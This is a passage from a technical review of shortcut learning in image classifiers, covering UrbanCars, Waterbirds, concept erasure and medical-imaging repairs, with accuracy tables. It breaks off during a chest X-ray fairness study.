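Much of this work uses UrbanCars, a dataset that Li, Evtimov and colleagues introduced in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds, such as country roads, and country objects, such as cows or horses, at the same 95% rates. The two shortcuts, background and object, are independent given the type of car. Both therefore match the label in 90.25% of images, only the background does in 4.75%, only the object does in 4.75%, and neither does in 0.25%.

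The team trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and computed its home accuracy as the average of its accuracies on each kind of image, weighted by how often that kind appears in training. Each gap is the number of percentage points by which accuracy falls below home accuracy when the background, the object, or both are misleading.

Several of the repairs they tested need shortcut labels, which record what kind of background or object each image contains. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) sorts the training images into groups by car type and shortcut, and gives more weight to the groups on which the model currently does worst. Subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size. Ordinary training used the labels only to decide when to stop, so its results differ slightly between the three settings:

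| Labels available | Training | Home accuracy | Gap: background misleads | Gap: object misleads | Gap: both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Ordinary | 97.8% | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Background | GroupDRO | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Background | Subsampling | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Object | Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
| Object | GroupDRO | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
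| Object | Subsampling | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Both | Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Both | GroupDRO | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Both | Subsampling | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

When given only background labels, GroupDRO cut the background gap from 14.6 to 4.2 points but raised the object gap from 11.3 to 26.9. The gap for images where both the background and the object are misleading still fell, from 68.5 to 56.5. Reweighting the groups makes the background less useful as a predictor, but the object still agrees with the label 95% of the time within every group.

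Subsampling with object labels caused the worst relocation, raising the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2 points. The resulting model was right on only about a third of images with a misleading background. In the linear theory, a group can lose accuracy because a helpful shortcut no longer offsets a misleading one, but this cannot explain the whole result. Neutralising the object should have considerably raised accuracy on images where both shortcuts had been misleading, but it rose only from 28.8% to 30.7%. The background probably also gained weight relative to the car itself. If the two car types are equally common, subsampling by object keeps only about a tenth of the training images, which makes the car harder to learn.

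Relocation did not occur when the methods had labels for both shortcuts. GroupDRO and subsampling then reduced all three gaps but also lowered home accuracy. Subsampling, which by the same reasoning keeps only about 1% of the images, lowered it the most. A method that fits a separate classifier for each combination of shortcuts did better, with gaps of 2.2 and 1.0 points when one shortcut was misleading, no gap when both were, and a home accuracy of 89.0%. The relocation in UrbanCars therefore came from incomplete coverage, and repairing a model need not cause it.

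The published figures also make it possible to calculate how the partly repaired model would do in places where the shortcuts occur with different frequencies:

| Place | Ordinary training | GroupDRO with background labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Background uninformative, object as before | 89.6% | 92.8% |
| Object uninformative, background as before | 91.1% | 82.6% |
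| Both uninformative | 74.6% | 74.5% |

The repair helps when only the background stops predicting the label and hurts when only the object stops predicting it. When both stop, the repair barely changes overall accuracy, even though it narrowed the gap on the hardest images by 12 points.

Other methods try to infer the shortcut labels. Environment inference (EIIL), for example, trains a model briefly and uses its early predictions to infer where a shortcut misleads it. Li and colleagues found that the inferred labels depend on when this training stops. After one pass through the data, the model's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The extra pass also changed which shortcut EIIL reduced and which it made worse. Stopping after one pass left a background gap of 4.2 points and an object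 gap of 24.7, while stopping after two left gaps of 21.5 and 6.8.

Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, uses edited copies of the training images, some with the background swapped and others with the object swapped. It trains a separate final layer on each kind of edit, plus a small classifier that estimates which kind a new image most resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. This left gaps of 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with a home accuracy of 96.7%. The method does not need a label for every image, but developers have to know which shortcuts exist and be able to edit each one.

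### A watermark in ImageNet

The same team also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently from carton factories. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. When the team put a similar watermark on every validation image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across the models they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points, while accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7 points because the models associated the watermark with cartons.

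The evidence for relocation is weaker here than in UrbanCars. Adding the watermark raised a baseline model's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. When the team retrained the last layer on images with altered textures or, separately, altered backgrounds, the increase was 36 points in both cases. They interpret this as greater reliance on the watermark. But ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so the difference is three images. Across all classes, adding the watermark lowered accuracy by 25.4 points for the baseline, 25.9 after the texture repair and 25.0 after the background repair.

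### Newer scores on UrbanCars

The 2023 ranking of methods is out of date, but newer tests have found relocation again. Alavi reran UrbanCars in 2026 and found that JTT, a method that gives extra weight to images an early model got wrong, closed the background gap but widened the object gap to 16.4 points. Training on exact edits of both shortcuts closed all the gaps and reached 94.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 80.5% for GroupDRO and 20.0% for ordinary training.

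These scores are not directly comparable across studies. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars of 47.7% for ordinary training, more than twice Alavi's figure, and 68.9% for GroupDRO, which is lower than Alavi's. Wang and Lu averaged over two network designs and used a different training set-up. In their comparison, Last Layer Ensemble reached 72.1% and their own repair reached 77.3%.

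### Testing the theory of partial repairs

Alavi's theory predicts which groups of images gain or lose accuracy when developers remove one more shortcut. The theory assumes a linear classifier, so the experiments with deep networks test whether its predictions hold beyond that assumption.

In one experiment, Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs. He planted four shortcuts in the images: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each agreed with the label 95% of the time. He trained five networks for each of the 16 possible sets of removed shortcuts, and tested them on all 16 combinations of helpful and misleading shortcuts.

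Removing one more shortcut significantly changed a group's accuracy in 72.5% of the 512 comparisons, and 97.6% of those changes went in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when the removed shortcut had been helping a group that another shortcut still misled. Worst-group accuracy rose from 0.0% with no shortcuts removed to 70.9% with all four removed, close to the roughly 73% that the core feature alone supports. The worst group's margin rose at every step.

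One prediction failed. Once the developers had removed every shortcut that misled the network in a group, removing more lowered accuracy in that group by 8.5 points, although the theory predicted no change. The theory assumes that the core feature, here the animal, indicates the right label in these images, but the network often misjudged the animal, and the helpful shortcuts had been correcting its mistakes.

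Alavi then planted four more shortcuts but trained the model to ignore only the original four. The model did not learn to ignore the new ones. Its accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on groups in which only the new shortcuts misled. Of these 15 groups, 11 lost accuracy significantly and none gained.

The extra shortcuts also masked one another, as the theory predicts. In three of five runs, testing only for changed predictions detected none of the eight, while measuring how far the score moved detected them all.

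A second experiment used more realistic images, based on a standard benchmark called Waterbirds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the bird's background, water or land, agrees with the label 95% of the time. Alavi added a semi-transparent watermark that agrees 90% of the time, and used a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet:

| Shortcuts removed | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
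| None | 66.5% |
| Watermark | 85.8% |
| Background | 93.4% |
| Both | 98.2% |

The losses were smaller with the birds than with the cats and dogs. Removing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, and removing the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading. Of 16 comparisons, 12 showed a consistent change of at least one point, all in the predicted direction. The smaller losses fit the theory, because a network that recognises the birds well depends less on a shortcut.

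Whether refitting the last layer is enough also depends on how well the network has learned the core feature. On the bird images, refitting only the last layer with edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, close to that of full retraining. On the cats and dogs, where the network had been trained from scratch with all the shortcuts present, the same method reached only 19.0%, because the earlier layers had never learned to represent the animals well enough for a new last layer to classify them.

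Alavi's formula for how many faulty edits a repair can tolerate did less well. With only the background removed, a 5% rate of faulty edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, although Alavi had preregistered a limit of 10%. A correction for the rarity of waterbirds lowers the limit to 3% and fits the results, but Alavi derived it after seeing the failure.

### Removing a concept from the representation

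Unlike those repairs, which change the training images, concept erasure changes the model's internal representation. According to the theory, erasure can introduce a new bias when the concept and the label go together in training but not in use. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, measured this on Waterbirds, with the background as the only planted shortcut. Bird and background matched in 90% of the training images but only half of the test images.

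Their method looks for two perpendicular sets of directions in the representation, one that predicts the background and one that predicts the bird. A direction counts as background only if statistical tests show that it predicts the background better than chance and better than it predicts the bird. The method then deletes the background directions and trains a new linear classifier on the rest. The table compares it with LEACE and INLP, an older method that repeatedly deletes whichever direction best predicts the concept. Each cell in the middle columns gives the accuracies for the two types of bird.

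| Removal method | Usual background | Unusual background | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4%, 92.0% | 77.5%, 72.9% | 72.4% |
| INLP | 71.8%, 79.7% | 89.8%, 92.7% | 71.8% |
| LEACE | 61.1%, 78.6% | 91.1%, 95.4% | 61.1% |
| Joint subspace estimation | 91.9%, 88.8% | 89.6%, 89.6% | 87.8% |

The unrepaired model did worst on birds with an unusual background. Models repaired with LEACE or INLP instead did worst on the combinations most common in training, which is the kind of bias the theory predicts. The choice of method mattered only because bird and background were associated in training. When they were unrelated, the unrepaired model and every repaired one scored between 87% and 88% on the worst group.

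Joint subspace estimation largely avoided the bias, but it relies on the perpendicular directions describing the network well. In a language task where the shortcut was a pair of exclamation marks, it did about as well as LEACE. Holstege and colleagues suspect this is because the language model had mixed the two concepts. On celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the task and sex as the shortcut, joint subspace estimation had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 55.3% without removal and 59.6% with LEACE.

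### Deleting a named concept

Concept bottleneck models seem simpler to repair. They score an image on named concepts, such as "beak" or "cat", and then calculate the class from those scores. A developer can therefore delete a concept by setting its contribution to zero. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual linear calculation with a nonlinear one that adds up a separate curve for each concept.

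In one test, most training pictures of beds also contained a cat, while the test pictures contained dogs. Deleting the "cat" concept lowered the linear model's accuracy on beds from 0.78 to 0.00, but the nonlinear model's only from 0.87 to 0.82. Over six such tests, average accuracy across all classes fell from 0.850 to 0.781 for the linear model and from 0.848 to 0.831 for the nonlinear one. The linear model's accuracy fell by about 0.14 in each of the two tests that involved beds and by at most 0.06 in the other four.

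Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear model had relied entirely on the cat. They may be right, but they did not retrain either model after the deletion, and a model can fail simply because its remaining scores are no longer balanced between the classes. Their own test on Waterbirds shows how large this effect can be. When they deleted the background concepts from the nonlinear model, its accuracy on landbirds over water rose from 0.580 to 0.977, but its accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 0.893 to 0.361, because it was now calling most birds landbirds. When they retrained both models on the bird concepts alone, accuracy improved for both types of bird on unusual backgrounds, and the linear model improved more. Even so, the linear model recognised only 35% of waterbirds on land and the nonlinear one 41%.

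### How a cue spreads through the layers

Whether a repair works can also depend on where in the network developers apply it. Wang and Lu studied this by running the same network on two versions of an image, one with a visual cue and one without. At a chosen layer, they replaced the first run's activations at the cue's location with those from the second run, then let the network finish. If the cue's influence is still confined to that location, the replacement should remove it.

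Let $z(x)$ be the original image's score for the class the model predicts, $z(x')$ the score for that class without the cue, and $z_l$ the score after a replacement at layer $l$. Their measure, which they call withdrawability, is

$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')}$$

$W_l$ is 1 if the replacement removes the cue's whole effect on the score, and 0 if it removes none of it. Suppose an X-ray scores 3.0 for pneumonia with the word PORTABLE and 1.0 without it. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 1.2, $W_l$ is 0.9. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 2.8, $W_l$ is 0.1.

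Wang and Lu also measured locality, the share of the difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's original location. In 80% to 89% of the cases, depending on the dataset and the network, locality declined before withdrawability did, so the cue's trace was spreading while a local replacement could still undo its effect. In 86% to 93% of the cases, withdrawability later fell to a low level and stayed there, which they call lock-in. The median onset of lock-in was between 57% and 66% of the way through the network.

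Worst-group accuracy was 6.1 to 8.6 points higher with the best correction before lock-in than with the best correction after it. Wang and Lu then built a repair that chooses the layer separately for each image. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.8% on Waterbirds and 77.3% on UrbanCars, compared with 91.4% and 73.9% for the best single layer.

These results concern corrections at the cue's location. A late repair that changes the whole representation, such as LEACE, could still remove a cue that has spread. The method also needs an outline of the cue in every image. Developers can draw one around a printed word, but not around a scanner's noise pattern, which covers the whole image.

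An older experiment also found that a repair applied only near the end of a network can fall short, even if it isn't confined to a location. In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) trained networks on handwritten digits with stripes behind them, at an angle that depended on the digit, and tested them on digits without stripes. During training, they penalised each network for representing stripes in its second-to-last layer. Two networks reached up to 98% accuracy, but a third, whose middle layers were much wider than its later ones, reached only 84%. Its accuracy rose to about 98% when they also applied the penalty to its widest middle layer. They suggest that narrowing the representation had mixed the stripes with useful features, so removing the stripes damaged those features.

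### Erased concepts in image generators

Fixes to image generators also miss some cases. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six methods for stopping the image generator Stable Diffusion from drawing a chosen concept. They used 5,056 prompts that combined objects with sizes, colours and materials. The erased concept still appeared for about 23% to 35% of the prompts that asked for it or a variant of it, compared with about 92% before erasure. When they erased a broad category such as "vehicle", the generator still drew members of that category, such as "car", for more than 80% of the prompts that asked for them.

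Erasure also damaged other concepts. Of the concepts it was supposed to keep, the generator drew about 92% before erasure and 53% to 68% afterward. In 17% to 26% of cases, an attribute of the erased object moved to something else in the picture. For example, after the team erased "couch", a request for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

### From planted shortcuts to hospitals

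Experiments with planted shortcuts can show that relocation happens and when to expect it, but not how often it happens in hospitals. In UrbanCars, labelling two shortcuts is enough to avoid relocation. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, most individual regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital, and developers cannot confirm that a list of such clues is complete.

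The planted shortcuts also occurred independently of one another among images with the same label. Shortcuts in hospital data often occur together, so removing one may increase a model's reliance on another more than these experiments suggest.

Planting also makes exact edits possible, because researchers who pasted a car onto one background can paste it onto another. When Alavi used a generative model to edit the images, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true background. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 72.0% with generated edits, compared with 94.1% with exact edits. On the celebrity photographs, generated edits didn't help, with 42.8% against 44.8% for ordinary training. Developers who want to remove a scanner's noise from an X-ray have no original layers to recombine, so the results with generated edits are probably the better guide for them.

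Finally, the tests change only how often the planted shortcuts agree with the label. The cars and birds come from the same photograph collections as before, and their labels follow the same rules. A new hospital can have sicker patients, different scanners and a looser definition of pneumonia at once, so a model that passes all these tests may still fail there.

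## Medical repairs guided by explanations and tested on the same dataset

Most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither report nor test for shortcut learning, according to Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*. They reviewed 173 papers and analysed 37 in detail. Researchers who look for shortcuts in medical models often find an artifact using explanations of the model, then remove the model's dependence on it and measure accuracy on held-out images from the same dataset.

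### Finding the artifact

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) extended Reveal2Revise, a procedure that covers all the steps of a repair, from finding the shortcut to testing the corrected model. They applied it to photographs of skin lesions, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and heart recordings.

The 25,331 skin photographs contain real artifacts. Rulers and ink marks often appear beside malignant lesions, and coloured plasters beside benign ones. The team also drew a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's field of view, on 20% of the melanoma images and no others, so that they would have an artifact whose location they knew exactly. A ResNet50 trained on these images was right 87% of the time on clean test images. When every test image had the circle, its accuracy fell to 28%, and it diagnosed melanoma in 85% of the images that showed something else.

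The team used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the circle without being told about it. This method divides the model's output score among the neurons of each layer and finally among the pixels. They compared these shares for every pair of melanoma images and grouped the images with similar patterns. Images in an unusual group may share a shortcut. Grouping one class at a time matters because otherwise the groups may just reproduce the diagnoses.

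When the team compared pixels, the images with the circle formed a group because the circle is always in the same place, but the images with rulers did not. When the team compared neurons in a late layer and ignored position, both artifacts formed groups. A person still has to inspect each group, since an unusual pattern can also be a valid but rare sign of disease.

A very common shortcut may not look unusual. The team planted static noise in half of the heart recordings that showed an enlarged left ventricle. These recordings formed a group that did not stand out from the rest. The team identified the noise with another tool, which sorts the cases of each diagnosis by the typical ways the model reaches it.

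### A direction for the circle

The next step is to fit a concept activation vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the artifact. Write $a(x)$ for the activity that image $x$ produces at a chosen layer and $h$ for the direction. The bias score of the image is

$$s_{\text{bias}} = h^{\top}a(x)$$

and a high score suggests that the image contains the artifact.

One way to get $h$ is to train a linear classifier to separate images with the artifact from images without it, and use the classifier's weights. Pahde and colleagues recommend this for finding affected images. For corrections, they recommend dividing the covariance between the activity and the artifact label by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no label, this equals the average activity with the artifact minus the average without it. This difference therefore mixes the circle with melanoma if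 the two tend to occur together in the images used to fit $h$, as the theory of concept erasure predicts.

Developers can start with a few affected images, fit $h$, inspect the highest-scoring images that have no artifact label, correct the labels and fit $h$ again. Some of the high-scoring skin images contained rulers that the existing labels had missed. At every layer tested in two networks, the score detected rulers with an AUROC of at least 0.99 and the circle with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The choice of layer mattered more for pacemakers in chest X-rays, where the AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.98.

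Developers can also use the same direction to locate the artifact, by applying relevance propagation to the bias score instead of the diagnosis. This highlights the pixels that raised the score. The method worked fairly well for a timestamp planted in the endoscopy images. For the circle, the highlighted and true areas never overlapped by more than 16% (their shared area divided by the total area they cover), because the networks responded only to the circle's edge.

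### Three kinds of correction

The first kind, called Right for the Right Reasons, penalises the model during further training if its output depends on the artifact's pixels. Let $m$ be a mask that is 1 on those pixels and 0 elsewhere. The training adds the penalty

$$\left(\nabla_x \log f(x)\circ m\right)^2$$

where $\nabla_x \log f(x)$ measures how much the log of the output changes with each pixel and $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel. This needs a mask, so it cannot handle a change in brightness that affects the whole image.

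The second kind, RR-ClArC, penalises sensitivity to the direction instead:

$$\left(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x))\cdot h\right)^2$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer. The penalty is zero if a small step along $h$ leaves the output unchanged.

The third kind, P-ClArC, requires no training. It changes the activity while the model runs:

$$a'(x) = a(x) - \lambda(x)\,h$$

The amount $\lambda(x)$ can be set to give every image the average bias score of clean images. Suppose that $h$ has length one and that clean images score 2 on average. An image with the circle that scores 7 loses five units along $h$. A clean image that scores 4 loses two units, which may have contained information about the lesion. The reactive version, the conditional correction mentioned earlier, can avoid this by changing only images whose bias score indicates the artifact.

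### Accuracy after the repair

Pahde and colleagues tested each repair on clean images and on images with the planted artifact. They also measured the remaining sensitivity to the direction. They took the share of artifact images for which a small step along $h$ raises the output, and calculated its distance from one half. The result is 0 if steps raise and lower the output equally often, and at most 0.5. These are the results for ResNet50:

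| Images and artifact | Repair | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with artifact | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, black circle | None | 87% | 28% | 0.17 |
| | Pixel penalty | 84% | 51% | 0.19 |
| | Direction penalty | 86% | 76% | 0.00 |
| | Projection, always | 82% | 59% | 0.07 |
| | Projection, reactive | 87% | 60% | 0.07 |
| Endoscopy, timestamp | None | 97% | 62% | 0.30 |
| | Pixel penalty | 97% | 82% | 0.30 |
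| | Direction penalty | 97% | 96% | 0.07 |
| | Projection, always | 83% | 92% | 0.11 |
| | Projection, reactive | 97% | 92% | 0.11 |
| Chest, brightness | None | 81% | 44% | 0.33 |
| | Direction penalty | 82% | 79% | 0.00 |
| | Projection, always | 72% | 76% | 0.30 |
| | Projection, reactive | 81% | 76% | 0.30 |

Every repair raised accuracy on images with the artifact. The direction penalty raised it the most but still left a gap of 10 percentage points on the skin images. Some of that gap may exist because the circle hides part of the skin, which no repair can undo.

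Projecting out the direction for every image lowered accuracy on clean images by 5 to 14 points. The drops were larger in VGG16, an older network, where accuracy fell from 85% to 42% on clean skin images and from 97% to 78% on clean endoscopy images. The repaired VGG16 was more accurate on skin images with the circle (58%) than on those without it. The reactive version kept clean accuracy within a point of the original in both networks and was about as accurate as plain projection on images with the artifact.

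The best repair also depended on the network. In VGG16, the pixel penalty did better than the direction penalty on skin images with the circle (73% against 64%). The pixel penalty did equally well with automatically generated masks, even though those masks covered only the circle's edge.

### Where sensitivity and accuracy disagree

The sensitivity measure is a poor guide to whether a repair worked. With the pixel penalty, ResNet50's accuracy on endoscopy images with the timestamp rose by 20 points while its sensitivity stayed at 0.30. The measure counts how often a step along $h$ raises the output, not how much the output rises.

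The opposite happened in a vision transformer, a newer type of network. For this network, the team reported the size of the sensitivity directly:

| Repair of the vision transformer | Sensitivity, skin | Accuracy with circle | Sensitivity, chest | Accuracy with brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 | 27% | 0.38 | 25% |
| Direction penalty | 0.00 | 31% | 0.00 | 31% |
| Projection, always | 0.42 | 30% | 0.16 | 32% |
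| Pixel penalty | 0.24 | 59% | – | – |

The direction penalty brought the sensitivity to zero, but the model still failed on most images with the artifact. It no longer responded to that one direction, but probably still used the circle through others. The penalty is the square of the quantity that the sensitivity test measures, so a score of zero mainly shows that training minimized the penalty.

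The unrepaired model wrongly diagnosed an enlarged left ventricle in 43% of the heart recordings with the planted noise. Projection reduced this to 2%, but the sensitivity score got slightly worse, rising from 0.06 to 0.10. Accuracy on clean recordings stayed at 96%.

### The same dataset is not a new hospital

Pahde and colleagues trained on 80% of each dataset, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 10%, so the test images came from the same sources as the training images. They also added the same kind of artifact to both. The results measure how well each repair handles the artifact it targets when everything else stays the same. A new hospital could have different cameras, patients and artifacts. Reactive projection could also fail there if the local version of the artifact does not raise the bias score enough to trigger the correction.

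The accuracy figures also cover only planted artifacts. The team found the rulers, plasters and pacemakers and could retrieve images that contained them, but did not report accuracy before and after removing them. They also did not measure whether a model repaired for the circle depended more on rulers. Li and colleagues found this kind of shift from one shortcut to another in UrbanCars.

### Muting features in a sparse autoencoder

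A concept activation vector may mix the artifact with useful features. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate the two first. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. The team trained one on a classifier's second-to-last layer and measured each feature's correlation with the presence of the shortcut. They set the 1% of features with the highest correlations to zero, converted the rest back into ordinary activity, and passed the result to the unchanged last layer.

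They tested their method on skin images in which coloured plasters appeared with half of the benign tumours but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. The worst group was malignant tumours with a plaster. The table compares the method with Deep Feature Reweighting, which refits the last layer on balanced data. The labels record both the diagnosis and whether the image contains a plaster.

| Network | Repair | Worst group, 25 labels per group | Worst group, 200 labels per group |
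|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| | Refitted last layer | 20.6% | 73.0% |
| | Muted features | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| AlexNet | None | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| | Refitted last layer | 47.0% | 66.1% |
| | Muted features | 52.8% | 58.9% |

Muting features worked much better than refitting the last layer when labels were scarce. It worked even when all the labelled images were benign, reaching 74.3% for ResNet50 with 25 labels per group. With more labels, refitting the last layer matched it in ResNet50 and beat it in AlexNet, an older network. The test set had only 100 images per group, so sampling error alone is about 4 to 5 points, and small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

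Accuracy generally stayed level until the team had muted more than 70% of the features. They interpret this as a sign that shortcut and core features are well separated. It could also mean that many features contribute little to the diagnosis, and the team did not report comparing these results with muting random features. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the results do not show whether the fix would hold at another site.

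### Counterexamples that a teacher corrects

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes counterfactual knowledge distillation, which, unlike all the repairs above, does not require someone to name the shortcut. A generative model edits an image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the edit changed the feature that determines the label. If it did not, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label, and the classifier is retrained.

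In one of their tests, a model had to tell resting egg follicles from growing ones in images of rat ovaries. Growing follicles have more layers of cells around the egg, but they are also usually larger, so a model can use size as a shortcut. At first, the edits that changed the model's answer changed the follicle's size, but after the repair they changed the surrounding cells. Accuracy averaged over the four combinations of size and type rose from 65.9% to 83.9%, compared with 79.8% for the direction penalty and 76.6% for projection.

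Another test used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, with the hospital as the shortcut. The team chose 1,000 training images in which hospital and cancer were strongly associated, and measured average accuracy over the combinations of hospital and diagnosis. This average rose from 55.3% to 78.7%, slightly below the direction penalty's 81.3%. For a classifier built on UNI, a large network pre-trained on tissue slides, the gain was smaller, from 70.6% to 75.2%.

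This experiment tests whether a model can stop using the difference between two hospitals that both supplied training data. It does not test the repair at an unseen hospital. The follicle images also came from a single collection.

Both the new method and its rivals had information that developers rarely have. The rivals received perfect labels for the shortcut. In most experiments, the new method's teacher was a second network trained on data after the artificial association had been removed. The team tried human teachers only on synthetic pictures of squares.

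The results depended heavily on the quality of the edits. With three other generative methods, average accuracy on the tissue slides was between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than before the repair. A teacher that answered at random reduced accuracy on the squares to chance. Both results are consistent with Alavi's warning that faulty edits can undo a repair.

### Separating the disease from the shortcut

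*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares methods that split a model's representation into one part for the disease and one for the shortcut, and penalise statistical dependence between them. In one test, the disease was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the shortcut was the patient's sex. Sex and diagnosis were paired in the same way in 95% of the training X-rays.

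They tested the models on the dataset's ordinary test images and on a selection in which 95% of the images had the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were rare in training. They also measured how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the part of the representation meant for the disease, compared with 50% accuracy from guessing.

| Training | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, inverted test | Sex readable from disease part |
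|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Rebalancing repeats the rare combinations until all combinations are equally common. Adversarial training, the method described earlier that uses a second network, is used here to hide the patient's sex. Distance correlation and mutual information both measure dependence, and a method can minimise either one.

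Models trained with rebalancing alone diagnosed almost as well as those trained with the best methods, although the patient's sex could still be partly read from them. The readable shortcut therefore did little harm here, which fits the idea that a model can encode a feature without relying on it. Hiding the shortcut seemed to help more on retinal scans with planted noise. Rebalancing alone scored 0.90 on the inverted test and left the noise 80% readable, while adding distance correlation raised the score to 0.98 and lowered readability to 55%.

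The benefit also depended on how strong the association was in training. On the retinal scans, clear improvements appeared only when about 90% or more of the cases with the noise also had the disease. Müller and Berens argue that such strong associations occur in practice, citing a widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from a single source.

The inverted test is harsh, but it reverses only one association. All the test images came from the same datasets as the training images, and none came from an outside hospital. Müller and Berens also warn that a model may rely on other shortcuts once one is under control, but they did not test for this. *MIMM-X* (2025) extends the mutual information method to several shortcuts at once by giving each its own part of the representation, but it covers only shortcuts the developers already know about.

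### How removal can create a new cue

*SilverLining* (2026) argues that crude removal can create a shortcut, because a model can learn from the traces left behind, such as the black box over a knee marker.

The proposed solution processes images of every class the same way. A small network finds the patches and spatial frequencies that look most like shortcuts. The method then masks those patches and blends those frequencies with the frequencies of a reference image that lacks the shortcut. It can handle both a printed marker and a scanner's noise.

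*Supplementary Material for SilverLining* (2026) compares this with simple masking on pictures of animals. Shortcuts affected 95% of the training images and none of the test images. Ordinary training reached an AUROC of 0.77, simple masking 0.79 and the full method 0.87. The small gain from masking is consistent with the model using the masks as a cue, but masks that missed part of the shortcut could have had the same effect.

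The method's performance also depends on how much it masks. On pneumonia X-rays with a planted shortcut, AUROC was highest, at 0.930, when the method masked about 0.8% of the patches. Masking 3.1% lowered it to 0.907, which the supplement attributes to the loss of useful features. Masking 0.2% lowered it to 0.879 because too much of the shortcut remained. The supplement recommends testing with the shortcuts reversed to check that the model has not learned a modified version of them.

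*SilverLining* also reports that AUROC for chest X-rays rose from 0.72 to 0.77 in a test across institutions. It is the only repair compared here with a result from another site. The gain is evidence that cleaning the training images can help at other sites, but an overall score cannot show whether removing the intended shortcuts caused the gain or whether the model now relies more on other shortcuts.

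## Removing demographic information from chest X-ray models and testing at other hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained chest X-ray models to stop encoding patients' age, race or sex. They then checked at other hospitals how accurate the models were and whether they missed disease more often in some groups of patients than in others.

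### The experiment

Neural networks can estimate a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from a chest X-ray, and disease rates differ between these groups. The 2023 preprint of *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues) reports that in the Boston data used for training, 22.9% of X-rays from patients aged 80 or over show an enlarged heart, compared with 6.8% of those from patients aged 18 to 40. A model can therefore improve its score at detecting an enlarged heart by estimating the patient's age.

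The team trained 3,456 networks on the Boston data, one for each combination of four tasks, four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random starting points. The tasks were to recognise an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or an X-ray with no finding. The attributes were age, race, sex, and the combination of sex and race. The methods were ordinary training, resampling to make the groups equally large, GroupDRO, averaging the network's weights during training, and two kinds of adversarial removal.

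The team then tested the networks on five outside collections without retraining them. The table gives the share of X-rays with each label:

| Collection | Place | X-rays | No finding | Fluid | Collapsed lung | Enlarged heart | Outside settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 20.0% | 3.4% | 14.9% | Training |
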